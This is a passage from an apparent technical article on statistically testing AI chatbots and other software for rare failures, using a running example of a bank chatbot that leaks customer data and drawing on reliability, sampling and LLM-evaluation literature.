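| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 62,956 |
| 3 | 77,535 |

The engineers have to choose a row before they start testing. Suppose they plan for no failures, see one, and then extend the test to 47,437 conversations, hoping to see no more. A chatbot that leaks in exactly 1 in 10,000 conversations now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension would raise that probability again.

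### What the engineers believed beforehand

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the failure mass is small, which the rule of three does not. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the engineers believe before the test, and updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work this out for software that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with a particular form of complete ignorance about the failure rate, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

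t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. In the bank's case, 3,000 clean conversations give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean and a 23% chance that the next 10,000 will be.

Engineers who have worked on similar chatbots may have some relevant knowledge. One simple way to describe it is as a number of clean conversations they have already seen. The next table shows how much the bank's test then changes the 95% upper limit on the failure mass.

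| Prior experience, in clean conversations | Limit before the test | Limit after 3,000 clean conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.075% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0029% |

With no prior experience, the Bayesian limit agrees with the rule of three. The limit in the last row is far lower, but almost all of the confidence in it was there before the test. In a more extreme example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the system has that chance before testing it.

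A strong prior needs its own evidence, which the bank could look for in the track record of its development process. If the process has succeeded n times out of n, and the bank had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good chatbots, the sixth still has a one in seven chance of being bad. This assumes that the sixth is similar to the others, which may not hold if the bank has switched to a new language model.

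### Fixing a failure and testing again

The law (1 − p)^n holds only if the chatbot was finished before anyone drew the sample. Suppose a chatbot leaks in 1% of conversations, and the engineers find 30 leaks in a sample of 3,000. They add a filter that blocks those 30 exact conversations and rerun the test on the same 3,000. They find no leaks, so by the rule of three the failure mass would be at most 0.1%, but it is still about 1%. Most fixes are less crude and also prevent some leaks outside the test, but rerunning the old conversations can't show how many.

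Aguilar Martín proves how much weaker the guarantee becomes when a program may depend on the test data. For a program fixed in advance, N clean samples limit the failure mass to ln(1/δ)/N. If the program could have been adjusted to fit the sample, but takes at most ℓ bits to write down, the limit is

((ℓ + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / N.

The extra term is needed because there are fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) such programs, and the sample has to be large enough to catch every bad one. Even for a program of 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, the bank would need about 69 million clean samples to rule out a failure mass of 1 in 10,000. Large language models have billions of parameters, so testing them takes far fewer samples if a new set is drawn after each fix.

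New samples don't fully solve the problem if the engineers keep trying until a version passes. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, a language model could revise its game simulation up to six times, and each version was tested on a new batch of 120 random games. A single batch has a 4.6% chance of missing the rare rule, but the chance that at least one of seven batches misses it is 28%. In six of 20 runs with the smaller of two language models, the final program had passed without the rule.

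The bank can guard against this by dividing its 5% risk among a fixed number of attempts. If it allows five attempts at 1% each, each one needs 46,050 new conversations to rule out a failure mass of 1 in 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much less reliable the fix could make the software. The bank can keep its old test conversations to check that old leaks haven't come back, but it has to base its claim about the failure mass on conversations drawn after the last change.

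### Accepting a small failure rate

So far the bank has rejected any chatbot that leaks during the test. If it decides to tolerate one leak in 10,000 conversations but not two, it needs a tolerant tester. Goldreich (2016), in *Ramifications and related topics*, defines one using two distances, ε′ and a larger ε. The tester must accept systems within ε′ of the property and reject those more than ε away, each with probability at least 2/3.

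An ordinary tester is already slightly tolerant. Goldreich observes that if a tester makes q queries, each uniformly distributed, a distance of up to 1/(10q) lowers its probability of accepting by at most 0.1. The same reasoning applies to samples from any input distribution. With 10,986 conversations, a chatbot that leaks once in 110,000 passes at least 90% of the time. One that leaks once in 10,000 passes only a third of the time, so the simple test is too strict for a bank that tolerates this rate.

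To distinguish a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, the bank needs roughly 160,000 conversations. For example, it can sample 157,100 and accept the chatbot if at most 22 contain a leak. A chatbot with the tolerable rate would produce about 16 leaks on average, and one with the intolerable rate about 31. With a much smaller sample, the likely leak counts for the two would overlap too much to keep both error rates within 5%.

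The number of conversations needed depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. To accept a system that leaks in one conversation in 100,000 and reject one that leaks in one in 10,000, the bank needs about 63,000 conversations and can allow up to two leaks among them. But telling 1 in 10,000 from 1.1 in 10,000 takes about 11 million. As the gap narrows, the number of conversations grows with the inverse square of the gap.

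For properties that aren't pointwise, tolerant testing can take many more queries than ordinary testing. Fischer and Fortnow's *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties* describes a long list containing many copies of a function f and a single copy of its inverse g. An ordinary tester can use a few queries to check that g undoes f at random points. A tolerant tester has to accept the list even if g is completely wrong, because g is such a small part of it. It must therefore work out from f alone whether an inverse exists, which is hard. The paper also constructs properties of binary strings that an ordinary tester can check with a fixed number of queries, while any tolerant tester needs more queries as the string gets longer.

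### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume that the judge is always right. Two numbers describe a judge that isn't. Its sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it lets through. The share of all outputs that it flags is then

flag rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Solving for p gives a corrected estimate of the failure mass:

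p = (flag rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and flags 5% of conversations. The corrected failure mass is (5% − 2%)/0.88, or about 3.4%.

The correction works poorly when violations are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose a chatbot leaks once in 10,000 conversations and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. In 30,000 conversations, the judge flags about 300 harmless ones and about three real leaks. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 17 from one sample to the next, so three extra flags would not be noticeable. Even if the bank knew the false-alarm rate exactly, it would need about 14 million conversations to tell this chatbot from one that never leaks, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If the false-alarm rate were actually 0.9% instead of the assumed 1%, the corrected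 estimate would be off by 0.11 percentage points, which is 11 times the chatbot's failure mass.

Most of the failures that automated judges flag can be false alarms. Moshood and colleagues' judges flagged 312 apparent failures among the reworded requests, and human reviewers confirmed only 19 of them (6.1%).

Rewording the requests, rather than the judges, caused some of the other errors. In 159 of the 312 cases, it had changed the request's harmful intent. In 94 of the 135 cases where the intent was the same or unclear, the reviewers decided that the response did not actually comply. In a general sample of 150 reworded requests, 89% kept the original intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones. Faulty test prompts are much more likely to look like failures, so an average error rate for the whole test set can badly understate how common they are among the flagged cases.

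If people review every flagged output, false alarms no longer matter much, but missed violations still do. Suppose the judge catches 80% of leaks and the reviewers make no mistakes. To rule out a failure mass of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the bank now needs about 37,400 conversations without a confirmed leak (29,956 divided by 0.8). With a 1% false-alarm rate, the reviewers would have to read about 370 of them. The bank can only do this calculation if it knows the judge's sensitivity, which is the 80% in this example. Moshood and colleagues could not estimate the sensitivity of their judges, because nobody reviewed the responses that the judges had not flagged. Taking more samples also won't reveal a kind of leak that the judge never recognises.

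### Rates that sampling can't reach

A low failure rate may still be too high for a system with many users. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million means 1,000 failures a day. A system that passes a test of 29,956 samples with no failures could still have a failure rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 100,000 failures a day.

Suppose the bank expects a million conversations next year and wants a 90% chance that none contains a leak. The failure mass would have to be about one in ten million. To show this with 95% confidence, the bank would need more than 28 million clean test conversations, or 28 years of traffic. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an ignorant observer, it would still need nine million. They note that the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong.

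Engineers in civil aviation met this problem long ago. A common requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is not excessive, because it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a similar system, one with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average with a single copy running continuously, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

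Repairing faults during testing doesn't save enough time. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the first six repairs lowered the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If progress continued at the same pace, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find and removing them helps less.

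Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years.

Both papers conclude that testing alone can't certify such low failure rates before a system goes into use. Littlewood and Strigini think other evidence, including good engineering practice, mathematical proofs and backup systems built by separate teams, can strengthen the case somewhat, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. One alternative is to design the surrounding system so that no single program has to be that reliable. At the time, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

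Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the question and found their main argument still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt was now whether the simulation and the judge could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. AI developers face much the same situation. They can run many copies of a model in parallel and may be able to run a few million test conversations, but a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag tens of thousands of them.

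*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, uses conservative Bayesian inference to get the most from limited testing. This method relies only on beliefs that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the bank can justify only 90% confidence that its chatbot leaks at most once in 100,000 conversations. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 10% chance that the rate is just above one in 10,000. About 8,300 clean conversations then raise the bank's confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 to 95%. Without the prior belief, the bank would need almost 30,000. The study finds such arguments feasible for only some combinations of required reliability and prior belief.

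In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) pursue a more modest goal, confidence that a self-driving car will probably not cause an accident during its early use. They formalise the common practice of starting with limited operation and expanding if nothing goes wrong. The formula for an ignorant observer gives a rough idea of how quickly use could expand. After 30,000 clean test conversations, the bank could be 90% confident that the next 3,333 would also be clean, and if they were, it could allow slightly more in the next stage. During these stages, some customers would be exposed to any failures the test had missed.

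The environment may also change as use expands. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, therefore lets the probability of a catastrophic failure per mile vary with driving conditions. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a separate failure rate for each kind of conversation. Estimating rates far below one in a million requires methods that direct sampling towards likely failures.

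## Spending the budget when failures cluster

With n independent samples, the chance of missing every leak is (1 − p)^n, where the failure mass p is the probability that a sampled conversation contains a leak. This chance doesn't depend on where the failures are, so a chatbot that leaks only in conversations about customers who have died is no harder to catch than one that leaks equally often at random.

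The number of leaks in the sample follows the same binomial distribution whether or not the leaks are clustered, so the bank's engineers have to read the conversations to find a cluster. If three leaks in 30,000 conversations all concern dead customers, the engineers can test more conversations on that topic instead of waiting for the next leak to turn up by chance.

Clustering matters more when the bank wants to promise something to every group of customers, or when its test prompts resemble each other. If the engineers have some idea where the clusters might be, they may also be able to use the clustering to do better than random sampling.

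### Leak rates within small groups

Suppose a group of customers accounts for a share w of all conversations, and the chatbot leaks in a share r of that group's conversations. The group alone adds w × r to the failure mass. If the failure mass is at most ε, then

r ≤ ε / w.

For a bank that has ruled out a failure mass above 0.1%, this leaves the following room.

| Group's share of conversations | Highest possible leak rate within the group |
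|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

A chatbot with an acceptable average can therefore leak in every single conversation with a group that makes up one-thousandth of the traffic.

Larger random samples are an inefficient remedy. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate in such a group is at most 1%, the bank would need about 300,000 random conversations, because only about 300 of them would come from the group. If the engineers can identify the group in their logs, they need only 299 conversations from it.

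Checking 100 groups this way takes 29,900 conversations. As long as the bank rejects the chatbot on any leak, it doesn't need a stricter standard for each group just because there are 100 of them. If one group's leak rate is above 1%, the chatbot can pass only if all 299 conversations from that group are clean, which has a probability below 5%. But the test becomes strict overall. A chatbot that leaks once in 10,000 conversations in every group would fail it 95% of the time.

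### Test prompts that resemble each other

Engineers often write a modest number of templates and have a language model paraphrase them. Suppose they write 100 templates with 100 paraphrases each, and the chatbot leaks on every paraphrase of 1% of the templates they might have written, and on nothing else. The test misses the problem if none of the 100 templates is a bad one, which has a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 10,000 independent prompts, that probability would be practically zero. Even 299 prompts, each from a different template, would have only a 5% chance of missing the problem.

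Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have with the same number of independent observations. For clusters of k outputs each, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same template, not the ratio between test and deployment distributions that it denoted earlier. This correlation equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between templates. The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each output has variance σ², the sum of k outputs from one template has variance kσ², plus ρσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. The total is kσ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ), compared with kσ² for independent outputs.

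The effective sample size is the number of outputs divided by the design effect. In the bank's example, all paraphrases of a template give the same result, so ρ is 1, the design effect is 100, and the 10,000 prompts have an effective sample size of 100.

Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research lab, calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even with a much weaker correlation, ρ = 0.1, a benchmark with 25 prompts per template has an effective sample size only 29% of its nominal size. She warns against putting the effective sample size into (1 − p)^n, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no failures. She recommends a beta-binomial model instead, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

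The effective sample size shortcut and the beta-binomial model can give noticeably different answers. For 520 prompts in 52 templates of ten, with ρ at 0.1 and a failure mass of 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.5% if the prompts were independent. The shortcut reduces the sample size to 274, which raises that chance to 6.4%. The beta-binomial model gives 2.6%.

### How large is the design effect in practice?

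Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on benchmarks whose questions come in groups. His clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE²(ordinary) + (1/n²) × sum over such pairs of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and each pair counts twice, once in each order. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

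Miller found that, for Anthropic models, the clustered standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, was 3.05 times the ordinary one. Squaring this ratio gives a design effect of about 9.3. *Who Gets Named*, a 2026 study of which people language models name in their answers, reports a design effect directly. It used 120 prompts and collected 20 answers to each, five from each of four models.

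| Data | What forms a cluster | Outputs | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (Miller) | questions about one passage | 9,622 | 9.3 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM (Miller) | one mathematics question in ten languages | 2,500 | 3.5 | about 700 |
| RACE-H (Miller) | questions about one passage | 3,498 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| *Who Gets Named* | answers to one prompt | 2,400 | 5.9 | 407 |

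Even a tiny correlation within clusters can matter when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. For the typical pair, the correlation within subjects was 0.001, but the design effect was 1.88. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because most of the gap between the two models came from particular subjects.

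Fourteen clusters are too few for a precise estimate of the correlation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual normal approximation also fails on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. When data are clustered, that threshold applies to the number of clusters, so a test with 10,000 prompts from 14 templates is a small evaluation.

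*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's formula with a mixed-effects model that assumes the same correlation in every cluster. The two can give different results if some passages have nearly identical questions and others don't. Miller's formula is then the safer choice because it works directly from the observed scores. A difference between the two results is also a sign that the correlation varies between clusters.

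Real traffic can be almost free of this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a website where people enter a prompt and compare two models' answers. Users rarely repeated each other's prompts, and allowing for correlation within prompts changed the typical standard error by less than 0.1%. The bank's logs may resemble Arena's data, except that one customer can write many similar messages. The engineers can avoid most of the correlation by taking at most one conversation per customer, although this gives frequent users less weight than they have in real traffic.

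Reports don't always contain enough information to correct for clustering. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal for four of 328 harmful prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number that were harmful, only that one of the four prompts produced harmful responses about half the time. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

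### New prompts or repeated runs?

Because outputs vary between runs, the engineers could also spend their budget on running each prompt more than once. Suppose they run n prompts K times each. Miller shows that the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(V + W/K) / n,

where V is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to another, and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. More runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per prompt reduce the variance by a third and four runs reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

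Repeated runs also use budget that could go to new prompts. If the total number of runs B = nK is fixed, the variance becomes (KV + W)/B, which grows with K. In Miller's example, running 1,000 prompts six times each gives 2.7 times the variance of running 6,000 prompts once each.

Running K new prompts once each is also at least as likely to detect a failure as running one prompt K times. A prompt that fails with probability q passes all K runs with probability (1 − q)^K. This function is convex in q, so its average over all prompts is at least (1 − q̄)^K, where q̄ is the average of q and (1 − q̄)^K is the chance that K new prompts all pass. If the chatbot always gives the same answer to a given prompt, repeats add no information.

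Repeats start to make sense when good prompts are expensive. If creating a prompt costs c times as much as running it once, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about

K = √(c × W/V).

With Miller's values and c at 8, the engineers should run each prompt four times. c may be far higher for writing an agent task with its own files and accounts, which would justify more repeats.

Recent studies mostly favour new prompts. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which studied programming problems, recommends running each problem two or three times in a pilot to measure V and W, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used 200 questions from MMLU, an older exam benchmark, and found that differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Its budgeting method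 therefore adds questions first, and new wordings of the prompt only when the questions run out.

A few repeats can still be worthwhile. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses the disagreement between runs of the same task to limit the estimation error. If the repeats mostly agree, the method can give a narrower confidence interval for the same budget.

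### Dividing the input space into strata

The engineers can improve on simple random sampling by dividing all possible inputs into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and fixing the number of samples from each. Under proportional allocation, a stratum with a share wᵢ of the traffic gets n × wᵢ of the n samples. This never lowers the chance of detecting a failure compared with simple random sampling.

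To see why, let pᵢ be the failure rate in stratum i. The test misses every failure with probability

(1 − p₁)^(n w₁) × (1 − p₂)^(n w₂) × …

The logarithm of this is n times the weighted average of ln(1 − pᵢ). Because the logarithm is a concave function, a weighted average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the weighted average:

n Σ wᵢ ln(1 − pᵢ) ≤ n ln(Σ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) = n ln(1 − p).

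The right-hand side is the logarithm of (1 − p)^n, the miss probability for simple random sampling. The two sides are equal only if the failure rate is the same in every stratum. The rule of three therefore remains valid for a stratified sample with no observed failures, though it is slightly conservative.

Suppose the bank divides its traffic into 1,000 equally common strata, and the chatbot leaks in half of the conversations in one of them. The failure mass is 0.05%. Sampling five conversations from each stratum misses the problem with probability 0.5⁵, so it detects the problem 96.9% of the time. A simple random sample of 5,000 detects it 91.8% of the time. The random sample does worse because, although it also contains five conversations from the bad stratum on average, about a quarter of such samples contain three or fewer.

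A simple random sample would need about 6,930 conversations to match the stratified one, so stratifying reduces the number needed by 28%. If testers already knew which stratum to suspect, five conversations from it would give the same 96.9% chance of finding at least one failure.

The advantage disappears if the strata don't line up with the failures. If the bad stratum leaks in only 1% of its conversations, both methods detect the problem 4.9% of the time.

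Other ways of allocating the samples can do much worse than random sampling. Suppose the bank has ten account types, one of which makes up 90% of the traffic, and the chatbot leaks only in conversations about that type, at a rate of one in 1,000. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has a 93% chance of detecting the problem. If the engineers instead test 300 conversations about each type, the chance falls to 26%, because only 300 of their tests cover the type with leaks, compared with about 2,700 in the random sample.

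Proportional allocation is the only rule that never does worse than random sampling, wherever the failures are. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) set out this result in *Proportional sampling strategy*, but stress that proportional allocation is not always the best rule. An engineer with good reason to suspect a stratum should test it more heavily.

If the proportions don't come out as whole numbers, Chen, Tse and Yu recommend giving each stratum one test, then giving each further test to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate so far. An engineer with no strata in mind can divide the inputs into as many equal parts as there are tests and draw one input from each. In a study of programs with inserted errors, this improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, and by 27% at best.

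### What software testers found

Software testers have argued about partition testing versus random testing since the 1970s. In partition testing, they divide the inputs by feature or by path through the program and test each part. Chen, Tse and Yu recount that a 1979 textbook called random testing "probably the poorest" method, while another book of the time recommended it for the final testing of a program.

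In 1984 Duran and Ntafos compared random testing with partition testing in simulations and experiments, and found partition testing only marginally better with the same number of tests. If dividing up the inputs takes much work, random testing may find more faults for the same effort. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) expected to overturn this result, but their own experiments came out much the same. *Partition testing does not inspire confidence* concludes that partitions are valuable when they are narrowly based on expected failures, but that as usually practised they add little confidence when a test finds no failures.

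Weyuker and Jeng explained the pattern in 1991 with the first formal analysis. Partition testing works well when at least one part contains a high density of failures. Partition testing can be many times less effective than random testing when failures are thinly spread over parts that get few tests. The 1,000 strata and the ten account types above are examples of these two cases.

The time needed for analysis sets a stricter limit on systematic testing. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* models an ideal systematic method in which every test adds to the tester's confidence, and shows that random testing is more efficient if the analysis for each test takes longer than a certain time.

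### Spreading the tests out

Failures in ordinary software tend to cluster. For *Data diversity*, Ammann and Knight (1988) studied the input regions in which a few experimental programs failed and found that they were locally continuous. They therefore proposed that a program that fails on some input retry with an equivalent input, which may lie just outside the failure region. Bishop (1993) reports in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* that nearly all the faults he examined in control functions for nuclear reactors produced failures in contiguous "blobs".

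Bishop considered systems whose inputs change gradually. A slowly drifting sensor reading can stay outside a blob of failing inputs for a long time, then cause repeated failures once it enters. A long run without failures on such inputs is therefore weaker evidence than an equally long failure-free run on independent inputs. A chatbot test that uses a single week's conversations could have the same weakness if most of them are about the same banking outage.

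If failures form contiguous regions, successes do too, and an input close to one that has already passed is less likely to fail. Adaptive random testing therefore favours inputs far from those already tested. For each new test, the original version, described in *Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2009), generates several random candidates and runs only the one whose nearest tested input is farthest away. On most of 12 numerical programs with inserted errors, this method needed 30–50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

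Chen and Merkel (2008) prove in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* that a tester with no information about where the failures are can at best halve the expected number of tests that random testing needs to find the first failure. Suppose the failures fill one region covering a thousandth of the input space, and the tester knows its size, shape and orientation but not its position. Each test can rule out at most a thousandth of the possible positions. The ideal strategy is a regular grid of 1,000 tests, which is certain to hit the region and does so after about 500 tests on average. Random testing takes 1,000 on average, because many of its tests cover positions that earlier tests already ruled out.

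The saving is larger for a tester who wants to be nearly certain of hitting the region. The ideal grid needs 950 tests for a 95% chance, while random testing needs 2,995. But the grid must fit the region perfectly, and nobody knows how to construct one for the space of possible conversations.

Arcuri and Briand (2011) question whether adaptive random testing is useful at all. They argue that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs with unrealistically high failure rates. In *Adaptive random testing*, they ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. The method must compare every candidate with every earlier test, so the work grows with the square of the number of tests. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even with a fixed number of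 tests and ignoring the time spent on comparisons, adaptive random testing was only slightly better than random testing.

In the blog post *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replied that he would not believe any conclusions about testing drawn from artificial faults, because such faults may not resemble the mistakes programmers make. His own group tests only real software with real faults. If this objection is right, it also weakens the case for adaptive random testing, since the 12 programs in the favourable experiment had artificial errors too.

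The objection that choosing tests takes too much computation is much weaker for language models. With ten candidates per test, choosing 10,000 tests requires about 500 million comparisons, which a computer can do in minutes if each prompt is represented as a list of numbers. Running the chatbot on those tests takes almost 14 hours at five seconds per test. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon and Feldt (2025) applied adaptive random testing to prompt templates, using several measures of how much two texts differ and taking earlier pass or fail results into account. They found failures with fewer tests than usual and got more varied outputs.

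But the distance measure has to place prompts that trigger the same failure close together. "My husband died last month" and "I am the executor of an estate" share almost no words, but may trigger the same leak. Tests chosen for their distance from each other are also not independent samples from the traffic, so the bank can't apply the rule of three if it finds no failures.

### Do language models fail in clusters?

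The evidence for language models is less direct than for numerical programs, but it suggests that failures cluster tightly by prompt and source text. If the clusters in Miller's data were equal in size, his design effects would imply a correlation of about 0.5 between questions on the same DROP passage and 0.3 between translations of the same MGSM question. In *Who Gets Named*, the correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.26. Broad subjects seem to matter much less. The typical correlation on MMLU-Pro was 0.001, although that figure describes differences between two models, not their failures. Stratifying by subjects as broad as "law" or "chemistry" may therefore help little.

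Search experiments support the same conclusion. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) describes a program that uses the results of earlier tests to choose new ones. Across three case studies, the program found substantially more failing inputs than random testing in nearly all configurations. It also beat combinatorial testing, which systematically covers combinations of input features. A guided search can only have this advantage if earlier results help predict where other failures are, as they do when failures cluster.

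The number of failing inputs may be a poor measure of success, because a search can find one cluster and collect hundreds of near-copies from it. When the search was also rewarded for variety, it found fewer failures but more types of failure in all five systems tested. Finding more types is probably more useful to engineers who want to know what is wrong with a chatbot.

Slice discovery looks for clusters of failures in test results the engineers already have. A typical method turns each input into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, groups similar inputs, and picks out the groups with unusually high failure rates. A person or a language model then describes what the inputs in each of these groups have in common. The bank might learn, for example, that the chatbot does badly when a customer mentions both a divorce and a joint account, a combination nobody had thought to list.

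Some of these slices will appear by chance. Suppose a chatbot fails on 5% of prompts at random, and the method examines 500 separate groups of 20 prompts. About eight of the groups will have a failure rate of 20% or more by chance. The engineers should draw new prompts from each suspicious slice before treating it as a real cluster. Slice discovery also needs a sample that contains failures. If the chatbot leaks once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of 3,000 will usually contain no leaks, and the method will have nothing to group.

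### Coverage-driven verification

Engineers who design computer chips have long faced a similar problem, since they can't try every input and a rare fault can be very expensive. Many use coverage-driven verification, which developers of self-driving cars have also adopted. The engineers list the features of a situation that might matter and the values each can take, and every combination of values becomes a cell in a coverage map. A program generates random tests within each cell, and the engineers count the tests and failures in each. They add tests to cells with few tests or frequent failures, and when an incident reveals a feature missing from the map, they add it.

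The bank's eight account types, five languages and 50 kinds of request give a map with 2,000 cells. The map is mainly useful for showing what the engineers have not tested. If none of their thousands of prompts were in Polish, an average over those prompts would not reveal it, but the map's Polish cells would be empty. The engineers can also check a fix on new conversations from the cell where a failure occurred, instead of replaying the conversation that failed.

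Existing benchmarks may leave many cells empty. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent requests from people trying to cause harm.

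Testing every cell a few times gives only weak evidence about each one. Five clean tests per cell would take 10,000 conversations, but in any one cell they would rule out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. Adding the customer's mood, with three values, would triple the map to 6,000 cells. The engineers can save tests by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination, which takes only 400 conversations for the original map. These would catch a leak that always occurs for joint accounts in Polish, but could miss one that also depends on the kind of request.

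A map can't reveal a failure that depends on a feature nobody listed, except by luck. The overall failure rate in a coverage test estimates the failure mass only if the engineers weight each cell by its share of real traffic.

The bank can split its budget to get some of the benefits of both approaches. If it draws 1,500 of its 3,000 conversations at random and finds no leaks, it can put an upper bound of 0.2% on the overall leak rate, compared with 0.1% if it had drawn all 3,000 at random. It can use the other 1,500 to test five conversations in each of the 300 cells its engineers worry about most. In any given cell, that gives it a 96.9% chance of catching a leak that affects half the conversations.

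## Testing specifications that relate several outputs

So far the bank's engineers have judged one conversation at a time, but a relational specification requires them to compare outputs. Suppose a lender's model gives each loan application a risk score, and the score must not fall when the applicant's debt rises and everything else stays the same. Two applications from the lender's files will rarely match in everything except debt, so a random sample contains almost no pairs to compare. The tester has to query the model instead, by taking an application, changing only the debt, and comparing the two scores.

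A test also has to compare the right pairs, because a model can be very far from meeting the specification and still pass almost every comparison of one kind.

### Two badly ordered lists

Varying the debt on one application from £1 to £1,000,000 in £1 steps gives a list of a million scores. The specification requires this list to be sorted, with ties allowed. If every debt level counts equally, the distance from the specification is the smallest share of scores that would have to change for the list to be sorted.

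Suppose a fault puts debts above £500,000 on the wrong scale, so that the scores rise from 500,001 to 1,000,000, then restart at 1 and rise to 500,000. Every score in the first half is higher than every score in the second, so repairing the list requires changing all the scores in one half, and the distance is 1/2. But a tester that compares neighbouring debt levels would find only one pair in the wrong order, at the £500,000 boundary.

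Comparing two random debt levels exposes this fault about half the time, but it rarely exposes the fault in the list of scores 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on. There, the comparison finds a violation only if both levels belong to the same swapped pair. The distance is again 1/2, because one score in each pair must change.

| Comparison | Chance of exposing the swapped halves | Chance of exposing 2, 1, 4, 3, … |
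|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring debt levels | 1 in 999,999 | about 1/2 |
| Two random debt levels | about 1/2 | 1 in 999,999 |

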